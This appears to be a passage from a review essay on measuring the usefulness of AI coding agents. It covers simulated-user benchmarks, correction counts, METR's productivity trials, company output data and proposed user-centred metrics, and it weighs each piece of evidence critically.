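In a trial, the agent receives the real user's first message and starts work. After each turn, the simulated user gets a summary of what the agent did and can stay silent, ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or ask the agent to look at something outside the code. The simulated user should speak only when the agent's work meets one of the conditions in the brief. At the end, a model judge inspects the code and decides which goals the agent has met. The trial passes if those goals make up at least 85% of the total weight.

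Another model labels the simulated user's messages. A correction says outright that the work is wrong, incomplete or off track, while a nudge only hints at it. The measure of effort is

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges.

Suppose the shop owner's export were one of the tasks, and the simulated user sent six messages.

| What the message does | Label | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Points out that order A is missing from the November file | Correction | 1 |
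| Asks whether the agent is sure about cancelled orders | Nudge | 0.2 |
| Asks for a column showing refunds | New request | 0 |
| Reports that the refund column is empty | Correction | 1 |
| Hints that the agent may be reading the wrong field | Nudge | 0.2 |
| Approves the work | Approval | 0 |

User Correction for this trial is 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4. If the finished export meets goals worth 90% of the weight, the trial also passes.

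### Stronger models needed fewer corrections

Seven models attempted every task twice in the same harness.

| Model | Pass rate | User Correction per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 | 21.0 |
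| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 | 36.2 |

Pass rate and User Correction had a strong inverse correlation (−0.92). The correlation was also strong when Wu and colleagues used stricter or more gradual measures of success, and it held on the harder tasks.

This result deserves a lot of weight because every agent had the same tasks, harness and simulated user. The simulated user also relayed the original requests about equally faithfully to all seven models, with faithfulness scores of 0.68 to 0.72. The model with the highest pass rate also needed the least correcting. Over 100 tasks, User Correction would total about 138 for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 217 for MiniMax-2.7.

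Although there are only seven models, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since a rough 95% range for the correlation runs from −0.54 to −0.99. But the result depends heavily on the weakest model, MiniMax-2.7. Without it, the correlation is −0.81, and the range runs from −0.98 almost to zero. Among the four models with pass rates between 52% and 58%, the two less accurate ones needed slightly less correction. Pass rates seem to separate strong agents from weak ones, but they may not help a buyer choosing between two or three similar agents.

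Part of the correlation also arises because both measures can count the same fault. Suppose an agent leaves the refund column empty. The simulated user objects, which raises User Correction, and if the agent still doesn't fill the column, the judge takes off points. Real users also correct unfinished work, so this overlap is realistic. But it means that the two measures aren't independent, and the −0.92 is little evidence about corrections made for other reasons, such as when an agent does the job but ignores its instructions along the way. A cleaner test would compare how many corrections two agents needed on the tasks they both solved.

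User Correction also measures only part of the user's effort. It roughly tracks c in the formula for time saved, but not the time spent writing the request or reviewing the result. The simulated user can't interrupt the agent in the middle of a turn or edit the code itself, as real users do. Reading the agent's work also takes it no effort.

It also doesn't include the time a user spends waiting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same pass rate and the same User Correction, but Opus took more than twice as long. Across all seven models, time per task varied almost fourfold and didn't closely follow accuracy. Some of the difference may come from the servers that ran the models, but a user would still have had to wait.

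The pass rates should not be judged against 100%, because even the reference patches passed on only 73 of the 93 tasks that had a usable one, or about 78%. Roughly 35% of the goals the patches missed concerned conduct, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing, answering a question or explaining the change. A patch can't show any of these, so agents lose the same points. In other cases the patch contained only part of the original work, or the original work was flawed. Claude Opus 4.8's 63% is therefore better than it looks. But an agent would have got no credit for explaining its changes well, which many users want. SWE-WhatIf, a later benchmark by Kim and colleagues, lets the judge read the agent's messages as well as its code.

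### Satisfaction scores that no user gave

In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) appear to provide more direct evidence, since they compared task success with satisfaction. They paired a coding agent with a second agent that keeps notes on the user's habits and advises the first. For the test, they rewrote the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues as vague requests and gave the simulated user one of 15 profiles based on real developers' sessions. With one profile, the simulated user usually answers in under 15 words and ignores every question after the first.

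With Claude Sonnet 4, the paired agent solved 59.7% of the tasks and the ordinary agent solved 18.1%. Average satisfaction was 3.62 out of 5 for the paired agent and 2.57 for the ordinary agent. For the paired agent, the correlation between solving a task and satisfaction was 0.74, so success accounted for about 55% of the variation in satisfaction scores.

However, these scores came from GPT-5 rather than from people. After each session, it took on the same user profile, read the full record and rated the agent. It also saw the complete issue, which a user with only a vague idea of the problem wouldn't have had. The paper's sample rating describes the problem as unresolved "per the evaluation", so GPT-5 seems to have had access to the test result in at least that case. If it usually did, this correlation, too, comes partly from how the scores were produced.

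Zhou and colleagues reviewed 30 of the scores by hand, and the human and GPT-5 ratings correlated at 0.86. This suggests that GPT-5 applied the profiles sensibly. But a person who reads a record afterwards hasn't waited for the agent or had to use its code. The 0.74 is therefore evidence about how a language model rates sessions. In the PULSE study, real users' ratings agreed less well with benchmark scores.

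Some failed tasks still scored 3.5 or more, 21.5% for the paired agent and 8.8% for the ordinary one (these appear to be shares of failed tasks). The researchers examined 44 such cases. In 61%, the simulated user was rewarding a systematic investigation, and in the other 39%, clear communication and visible progress. They count this as a good sign, because the agent was pleasant to work with even when it didn't fix the bug. That is reasonable if the user knows the work is unfinished and can build on it. But a user who mistakes a tidy explanation for a working fix is worse off than one who is annoyed and checks whether the bug is fixed.

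The study also had 17 real developers use the paired agent in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 86% of the second agent's 174 suggestions, at least in part, but they didn't rate finished tasks, and there was no comparison group.

### A user who reveals one requirement at a time

Unlike SWE-Together's simulated user, which mostly waits, the one in *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) opens with a vague request, looks through the agent's files after each attempt and then raises one problem at a time. It is modelled on the most common type of user in SWE-chat, an experienced developer who writes short messages and cares about exact details. *SWE-INTERACT* took 75 tasks from three existing coding benchmarks and kept the original graders. Trials averaged about seven user messages, but one of the longest had 27, and the simulated user ran 332 commands to inspect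 the agent's work.

| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with the simulated user | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 2.3 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 3.5 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 2.9 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | 2.1 times |

The same two models led in both settings, so the ordinary pass rate was still a fair guide to which agents were strongest. But it did not reliably predict how often they would succeed, since the leaders' scores fell by about half. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score barely dropped, and it moved from last place to third, but the scores of the bottom three are too close to rank.

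Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral simulated user that gave requirements more readily, but this helped little. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with this user, far below the 50.7% it solved with the original instructions, so the difficulty of the earlier user seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

The simulated user may not have passed on every requirement. In one task, the tests called a function without giving it a list of allowed websites, and the function had to use a built-in list to pass. The simulated user never mentioned this, so the agent failed on a requirement it had no way of knowing. A model labelled the causes of failure in 287 trials, and about 12% of its labels were for requirements the simulated user had left out. Even if one in eight failed trials failed only for this reason, counting those trials as passes would raise Claude Opus 4.8's score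 by about nine points, well short of the 24 it lost. Coding errors and forgotten requirements were much more common, each making up about a third of the labels.

The agents' ranking also changed with the model that played the user. When Claude Opus 4.7 played the user, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7%. When GPT-5.5 played the user, Opus 4.8 won by 30.7% to 24.0%. With 75 tasks per run, both gaps could be due to chance, but a buyer who saw only one of these results might have chosen a different agent than one who saw only the other. As the simulated user, GPT-5.5 sent far more messages than Opus 4.7 and inspected the code four to five times as often.

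SWE-INTERACT also includes a measure of how much an agent keeps rewriting its own code:

churn overhead = (lines changed in all revisions − lines changed in the final patch) / lines changed in the final patch.

If an agent changes 100 lines, then 60, then 40, and its final patch changes 80, its churn overhead is (200 − 80)/80, or 150%. A user who reads each revision has reviewed 200 changed lines to end up with 80. Churn overhead is closer to reviewing effort than anything in User Correction, although it ignores how hard each line is to read. Claude Opus 4.8 had by far the lowest churn of the five models.

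### Requirements that depend on who is asking

*PersonaCodeBench* (November 2026) tests whether an agent can satisfy a particular kind of user. It pairs coding tasks with simulated users, such as a student who needs explanations, an analyst who isn't allowed to change the database, and a shop owner who can't install software. Each user adds up to three requirements to the original task and reveals them as the work goes on. The researchers decide in advance what the requirements are and what evidence will satisfy them. The agent gets a joint pass only if its code passes the original tests and it meets every added requirement.

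On the 100 tasks in the public version, GPT-6 Astra had the best joint pass rate at 48%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 42% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 40%. Some failures would matter to almost any user. In one trial with the shop owner, the agent wrote a fix and a script for undoing it. It then ran the undo script to show that the script worked, which left the owner without the fix.

The researchers also looked at 1,962 trials, from many models, that had complete grades for both parts.

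| | Met the added requirements | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the original tests | 695 | 179 |
| Failed the original tests | 491 | 597 |

Agents met the added requirements in 80% of the trials where their code was correct and in 45% of those where it wasn't. Accuracy and fit to the user were only loosely correlated (0.35), and about one in five correct solutions was still unacceptable to its intended user.

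A buyer can't use that figure to estimate how often the same thing happens in ordinary work, because the researchers looked for tasks that GPT-6 Luna could solve in their original form but not with the added requirements. This selection also affects their main experiment on what makes the benchmark hard. Removing the added requirements raised Luna's joint pass rate from 19% to 45%, but the gap is probably larger than it would be for another model. Selection doesn't as easily explain why Luna's joint pass rate was almost the same, at 20%, when it received all the added requirements at the start instead of one at a time.

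The paper notes that meeting these requirements isn't the same as satisfying a person. A real shop owner might not care about a rollback script, or might care about something missing from the profile.

### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

SWE-Together's simulated user is hard to tell from a real one. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and had to pick the real one. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval is 40.5% to 51.6%, so they may have done slightly better than guessing, but they could not reliably tell the two apart.

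Looking real is a lower standard than reacting as a particular user would have reacted. *SWE-WhatIf* tests the second more directly. Kim and colleagues took 89 recorded sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did. They replayed each one with an agent told to repeat those actions and another told to avoid them. They scored each replay by the share of goals met, adjusted for effort:

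adjusted success = goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1).

Neither count includes the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals but needs seven messages where the real user sent five, its score is 80% × 6/8 = 60%. A good simulated user should usually give the better-behaved agent the higher score. That agent scored higher in 55.6% of comparisons with SWE-Together's simulated user, which isn't reliably better than chance, and in 66.3% with SWE-WhatIf's own simulated user.

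SWE-Together's simulated user was too passive. In 96.1% of its replays, it let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in. Its brief specifies when to send each recorded message, so it had little to say when a new agent did something unexpected. If the simulated user overlooks bad conduct and mainly objects to missing work, the correlation of −0.92 between User Correction and the pass rate is stronger than it would be with real users.

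The 96.1% may be imprecise because a model assigned the error labels and the researchers were testing a rival to their own method. They also ran every simulated user on GPT-5.6 Luna and had to write new briefs for some sessions. In about half of its replays, SWE-WhatIf's simulated user asked for work that the real user had never requested.

*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports better results for another simulated developer. In 171 replays, a model judge compared the simulated developer's follow-up requests with the real developer's. About 60% matched fully, 30% partly and 11% not at all. But the comparison covers only replays in which both made a substantive request, so it doesn't measure how often the simulated developer stays silent when it should object.

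Simulated users often seem to be too patient. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from a benchmark of conversations with tool-using agents. The simulated users varied less than the people did, gave more information at the start, and objected less when things went wrong. Many also gave more favourable ratings, which is another reason to be wary of the satisfaction ToM-SWE's users reported when their bugs had not been fixed.

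These differences can raise or lower an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents scored lower with simulated users than with real ones on hard tasks, and higher on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the user changed success rates by up to nine percentage points. The simulated users represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least accurately. Neither study involved coding, where users can inspect the work and may behave differently.

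Existing checks on simulated users can also miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether published quality measures could detect ten faults deliberately introduced into simulated users. SWE-Together's measures detected six. They missed users told to favour one agent and users told to pursue a different goal, and they did no better than chance at identifying users told to approve broken work. Any of these faults could distort a comparison between agents. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but were designed with these gaps in mind. In a comparison of six simulated users on 351 real sessions, the one that best reproduced real users' ranking of agents wasn't the one that behaved most like real users.

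For someone choosing an agent, how a benchmark ranks agents may matter more than how its simulated user behaves. Kim and colleagues compared the rankings of five models on three benchmarks with Agent Arena's ranking from live sessions. Of the ten possible pairs of models, DeepSWE, which has no simulated user, put two in the wrong order and tied a third. SWE-Together also got two wrong, and SWE-WhatIf got one wrong. Adding a simulated user may therefore bring a ranking closer to real users' experience, but the evidence is a difference of only one or two pairs.

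A simulated user can also stand in for one particular person. In another part of the study, 16 people who use coding agents each supplied one of their own sessions and watched a simulated version of themselves work with three unnamed agents. They marked 49% of the simulated user's replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. After reading the replays, 14 of the 16 ranked the agents differently from how they had predicted, and 12 learned that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. Each replay lasted at most three turns, so an agent that goes wrong late in a job could have looked fine.

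The best agent in SWE-WhatIf also depended on how the user worked. When the opening request was detailed, GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third. When it was brief, the two swapped places. The exact order is uncertain because there were only 26 detailed requests and 32 brief ones. Still, a team that writes careful specifications may do best with a different agent than a team that works out what it wants as it goes.

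## Whether people get more done with an agent

The formula for time saved subtracts the minutes spent on the request (w), corrections (c) and review (r), but users also wait. If i is the time a user sits idle while the agent runs, the expected saving on a job that takes d minutes by hand is

p × d − (w + i + c + r),

where p is still the chance that the final work is right. Idle time can be much shorter than the agent's running time. A user who answers email during a forty-minute run may lose only the few minutes it takes to get back into the job.

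### How a less accurate agent can save more time

Suppose a user has a steady supply of one-hour jobs and can give them to either of two agents. The agents and all the figures are invented. Agent A gets more jobs right but writes long patches, like the eleven-line filter for cancelled orders, while Agent B writes short ones.

| Minutes per job | Agent A (pass rate 85%) | Agent B (pass rate 75%) |
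|---|---|---|
| Work avoided on average (p × 60) | 51 | 45 |
| Writing the request | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting | 4 | 4 |
| Correcting | 6 | 6 |
| Reviewing | 25 | 8 |
| Time saved | 11 | 22 |

Agent B saves its user twice as much time as Agent A, although it would score ten points lower on a benchmark. On a one-hour job, A's higher pass rate saves an average of six minutes, but its patches take 17 minutes longer to review.

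If the job took eight hours by hand and the other times stayed the same, ten points would be worth 48 minutes and A would save more time than B. But bigger changes usually take longer to review. If review time grew in proportion to the job, B would still save more.

### Developers who were slower and felt faster

Researchers can measure the saving without estimating each term, by timing similar work with and without AI. METR did this between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

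The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long each task took, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

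The 19% also comes from developers' own records, but for those they only had to time work they had just done. To estimate the speed-up, they had to imagine doing the same task without AI if they had used it, or with AI if they hadn't. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about how much AI helped.

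Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. When developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and spent some of it prompting, waiting and reviewing instead. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task, and waiting took 4%, or about 5 minutes. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code.

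Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may partly explain why it felt faster. A satisfaction rating could easily reflect the lower effort, so it is a poor substitute for timing the work.

The trial's models are now obsolete, and its setting was hard for AI, with projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code and developers who already knew them well. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might well speed up people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The trial also found that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, and that finding is much less dated.

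### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
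| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so these data alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR still thought it likely that AI sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, and that the trial was missing much of the benefit.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

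Holding back even one such task can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one task like the one just described. All nine would take 36 hours by hand and 17.2 hours with AI, a saving of 52%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the trial will find a saving of 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI. Other developers ran an agent on one task while working on another, and couldn't say how long each had taken.

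If the trial was missing even a few tasks that AI lets developers finish in a tenth of the time, the true time saved was probably larger than the trial's estimates, though the trial can't show how much larger. Developers' refusal to work without AI may show only that they like it, and the developers of 2025 thought AI was speeding them up while it was slowing them down. That is a good reason to doubt small claimed gains. But their error was about 40 percentage points, which is too small to make a real slowdown look like a job done in a tenth of the time.

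### Faster work and more valuable work

Even if a comparison measures time perfectly, its result depends on which tasks it includes, because people change what they do when some tasks start to take less time. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time needed for a pull request. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, but now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

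- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 8/6, or 33%.
- The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 12/8, or 50%.

If the engineer chooses tasks sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two. For example, if the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), it rises by 41%, from 4 to 5.66.

The two figures differ much more when AI lets a person do a task in almost no time. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because AI has made it so quick. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in twenty minutes with an agent instead of two days by hand, but this doesn't save two days if the project didn't need a dashboard.

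Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

The gap between the reported gains in speed and value is in the direction METR expected, but there are good reasons to doubt the size of both gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

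Respondents also recalled that in March 2025, midway through the trial that measured a slowdown, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. Both results can be true because the survey and the trial covered different people and different work. But nobody timed the survey's respondents, and the trial's result is a reason to do so.

### A company that doubled its output

Companies can count their developers' output without running a trial. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

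Pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The share of changes that the company later reverted did not rise. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and controlled for anything that affected everyone in the same month. By that measure, AI raised output by about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among both users and non-users, so it could have come from something other than AI, or from AI through, for instance, automated review. The gain was 44% in newer repositories and only 12% in older ones, where it wasn't statistically significant. This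 fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured in large, mature projects.

Pull requests across the company more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
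| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares cover the same months as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. For those changes, r in the formula for time saved fell because nobody read them, and the agent's code may not have become any easier to check. When people did review pull requests, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size.

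Like the figures Cursor reported, a flat revert rate wouldn't reveal code that works but is hard to maintain, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out this problem. METR's maintainers turned down many passing patches because of it.

Other companies have run into the same bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that agents raised coding productivity but output did not rise to match. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Using AI to help with reviews may not ease the load on reviewers. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) who used it found it no easier to keep up.

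### More code than releases

After a change is merged, someone still has to combine it with other changes and release a version that people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI through these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

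| Measure | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Depending on the row, a vendor could truthfully say that its customers' output had risen by 1,630% or by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline from row to row with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines what the previous stage produced with fresh human effort. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage that gives equal weight to both inputs, this would mean

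output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

If code and effort both start at 1, doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, because somebody still has to review and release the code.

This limit is much looser if developers spend the hours they save on the bottlenecks, but even then output grows much less than the amount of code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a model in which people can move their time between coding and the rest of their job. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If they used to spend half their time coding, their total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, in the simplest version of the model. Kwa's own estimate is roughly 2.5, though he says that others at METR disagree. If the new code is 1.83 times as wordy as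 the old, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, output only about doubles.

The figure of 1.3 times may be too low because it counts releases, and a release with three new features counts the same as a release with one. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. More new apps appeared overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where many agents are used.

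### People and agents together

Besides overstating an agent's usefulness, a pass rate can make a helpful agent look useless. For *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) built coding tasks that neither a person nor a model could easily do alone. They used vague requirements, diagrams and old code with little documentation to make the tasks hard for models, and added tedious work and unfamiliar algorithms to slow people down. They kept a type of task only if a standard commercial model solved at most 5% of its trial versions and no leading model solved more than 10%.

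They then compared five models with 45 experienced developers, who worked both with and without AI.

| Who did the work | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Models alone | 0.67% |
| People alone | 18.89% |
| People with AI | 31.11% |

On tasks where an agent alone solved fewer than one in a hundred, people solved about 65% more with AI than without it. The agent's pass rate would suggest that it isn't worth using. The formula for time saved would also miss this benefit, because it gives no credit for a failed attempt that the user can finish or get an idea from. Luo and colleagues report that the breakthrough on a task sometimes came from the person and sometimes from the AI.

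Models alone scored near zero because of how the researchers chose the tasks, so that score cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail at ordinary work. The human percentages also seem to correspond to 17 and 28 solutions out of 90 attempts. If so, the size of the gain is uncertain. The benchmark measures how many tasks people can solve, not how much time they save on tasks they could have solved anyway.

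### What it costs to measure time

Time saved on work the user needed done is the closest measure of an agent's usefulness, and among the most expensive to collect. In METR's first trial, the researchers labelled 143 hours of video, which was 29% of the hours worked, so the total was about 490 hours. At $150 an hour, the developers' pay alone came to around $74,000. The resulting interval ran from 2% to 39%. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many tasks, or about $300,000 in pay, and newer models would be available by the time the results were published.

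In February 2026, METR (2026) used a much cheaper method, based on 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work in Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts by hand, and METR divided this by the time the staff had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, partly because of Cadillac tasks. One person checked eight pull requests and found that they wouldn't have done about half of the work without AI. The method also barely measures time spent on review. It counts a ten-minute stretch as working time only if the user typed a message in it, so someone who reads a long patch for half an hour without typing may seem to have spent almost no time on it. An agent that wrote bloated code would therefore get credit for the extra code, with little deducted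 for the time users spent reading it.

A newer design compares two AI models, so nobody has to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November, every participant had to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR gave each of them eight hours of active working time and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

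This comparison can't show whether using either model is better than working by hand, and it covers only one task, whose result can be checked with a stopwatch. Most code takes longer to judge. But a buyer choosing between two agents doesn't need to know how long the work would take without AI. A company could assign its ordinary jobs to the two agents at random and have developers log the minutes they spend on each job, including review and later repairs. It should not ask them to estimate how much faster the agent made them, because the developers in METR's study got that wrong.

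## Whether user-centred measures should replace or supplement task accuracy

A company can use time logs to see which agent saves its developers more time, but not whether the work they accepted was right. Pass rates measure correctness but leave out the time saved. None of the main critics of pass rates wants to stop measuring accuracy, but they disagree about what to add and how much the results should change how researchers build agents.

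### What the critics are asking for

The mildest proposals keep the existing accuracy tests. Slinko and colleagues keep a benchmark's tasks and grading and change only how the agent receives the work. Wu and colleagues report corrections alongside the pass rate in SWE-Together because they want evaluation to cover the user's effort as well as the result. Chen and colleagues designed PULSE partly to compare live ratings with benchmark scores. METR (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, but it warns only against a naive reading of the scores. Dong and colleagues point out that other fields already use both kinds of measure. Researchers assess medical AI on how well it communicates with patients as well as on its diagnoses, and AI tutors on encouragement as well as right answers.

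Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, arguing that researchers should change what they build. They say researchers keep making agents more autonomous and benchmarks harder without checking whether users benefit in proportion. Meanwhile, users struggle to tell the agent what they want, check its work and redirect it. Yet even Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that researchers should optimise for users "as well", and their measures depend partly on knowing whether the work is correct.

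Wang and colleagues also respond to a third view, that researchers should concentrate on capability because interaction problems will shrink as models improve, or stop mattering once people are no longer involved. Agents with higher pass rates needed fewer corrections from SWE-Together's simulated user, which is some evidence that interaction problems shrink as models improve. But Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of unusable replies in Jiang and colleagues' study, well above several weaker models, so not every problem shrinks this way.

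### Four qualities and how to measure them

Wang and colleagues name four qualities that an agent needs if people are to work with it effectively, and give a formula for each. The first is task alignment, which means that the user and the agent have the same understanding of the job:

task alignment = similarity(what the user wanted, what the agent took the request to mean).

To calculate this, someone has to write down what the user wanted and choose a way to measure similarity. One of the paper's suggestions is to compare the wording. In the shop example, "export last month's orders by order date" and "export last month's orders by payment date" share six of their seven words, so the agent's misreading would get a high score. Asking the agent factual questions about the requirements, as SWE-Clar does, would be a better test. Wang and colleagues also complain of a severe shortage of public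 coding conversations. SWE-chat helps with this, but a transcript may not include everything the user had in mind.

Steerability is how well the agent responds when the user steps in:

steerability = average similarity(what the agent did next, what the user meant it to do next).

The paper also proposes checking whether the agent pauses at sensible points, such as a choice between two designs, by comparing its pauses with an expert's. Both measures need a record of what should have happened, and there may be several good ways to follow the same instruction. Steerability is therefore probably the hardest of the four to measure now. Counting how often a user has to step in is easier, but it doesn't show how well the agent responded.

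Verification is the user's ability to tell whether the work is right:

verifiability = average agreement(the user's verdict, the correct verdict).

Researchers could measure this today by showing users a set of patches with known faults. It would be better to report the share of bad patches that users catch than how often their verdicts are right, which can mislead. Suppose 90 of agent A's 100 patches are good, and its users approve all 100. Only 70 of agent B's 100 patches are good, but its users approve those and catch 20 of the 30 bad ones. Users' verdicts are right 90% of the time for both agents, although A's users caught none of the bad patches and B's users caught two thirds of them.

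Adaptability is how much the agent improves with experience:

adaptability = average(performance after k sessions − performance at the start).

This is the easiest to calculate, because performance can be an ordinary pass rate. SWE-bench has 850 tasks from Django alone, and solving one has no effect on how an agent handles the next. A researcher could let the agent keep notes between tasks and see whether its pass rate rose. But a weak agent has more room to improve, so one that goes from 40% to 60% would score 20 points, while one that goes from 90% to 95% would score only five. A pass rate also wouldn't show whether an agent remembers an instruction its user gave last week, such as using the project's logging system instead of print statements.

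Verifiability needs a correct verdict and adaptability needs a performance score, so neither can do without some measure of accuracy.

### Three objections

If AI soon takes over coding, research on how people work with agents may be out of date before it is useful. Wang and colleagues reply that people will still have to decide what they want and judge whether they got it, and that some of the necessary information belongs to one person or company. They are convincing on this point, since a stronger agent might think to ask which date the shop's accountant uses, but someone would still have to answer. However, their reply doesn't show that today's measures will last. A count of corrections per session may mean little for an agent that works alone for a week. They also admit that they don't know whether full autonomy is the end state.

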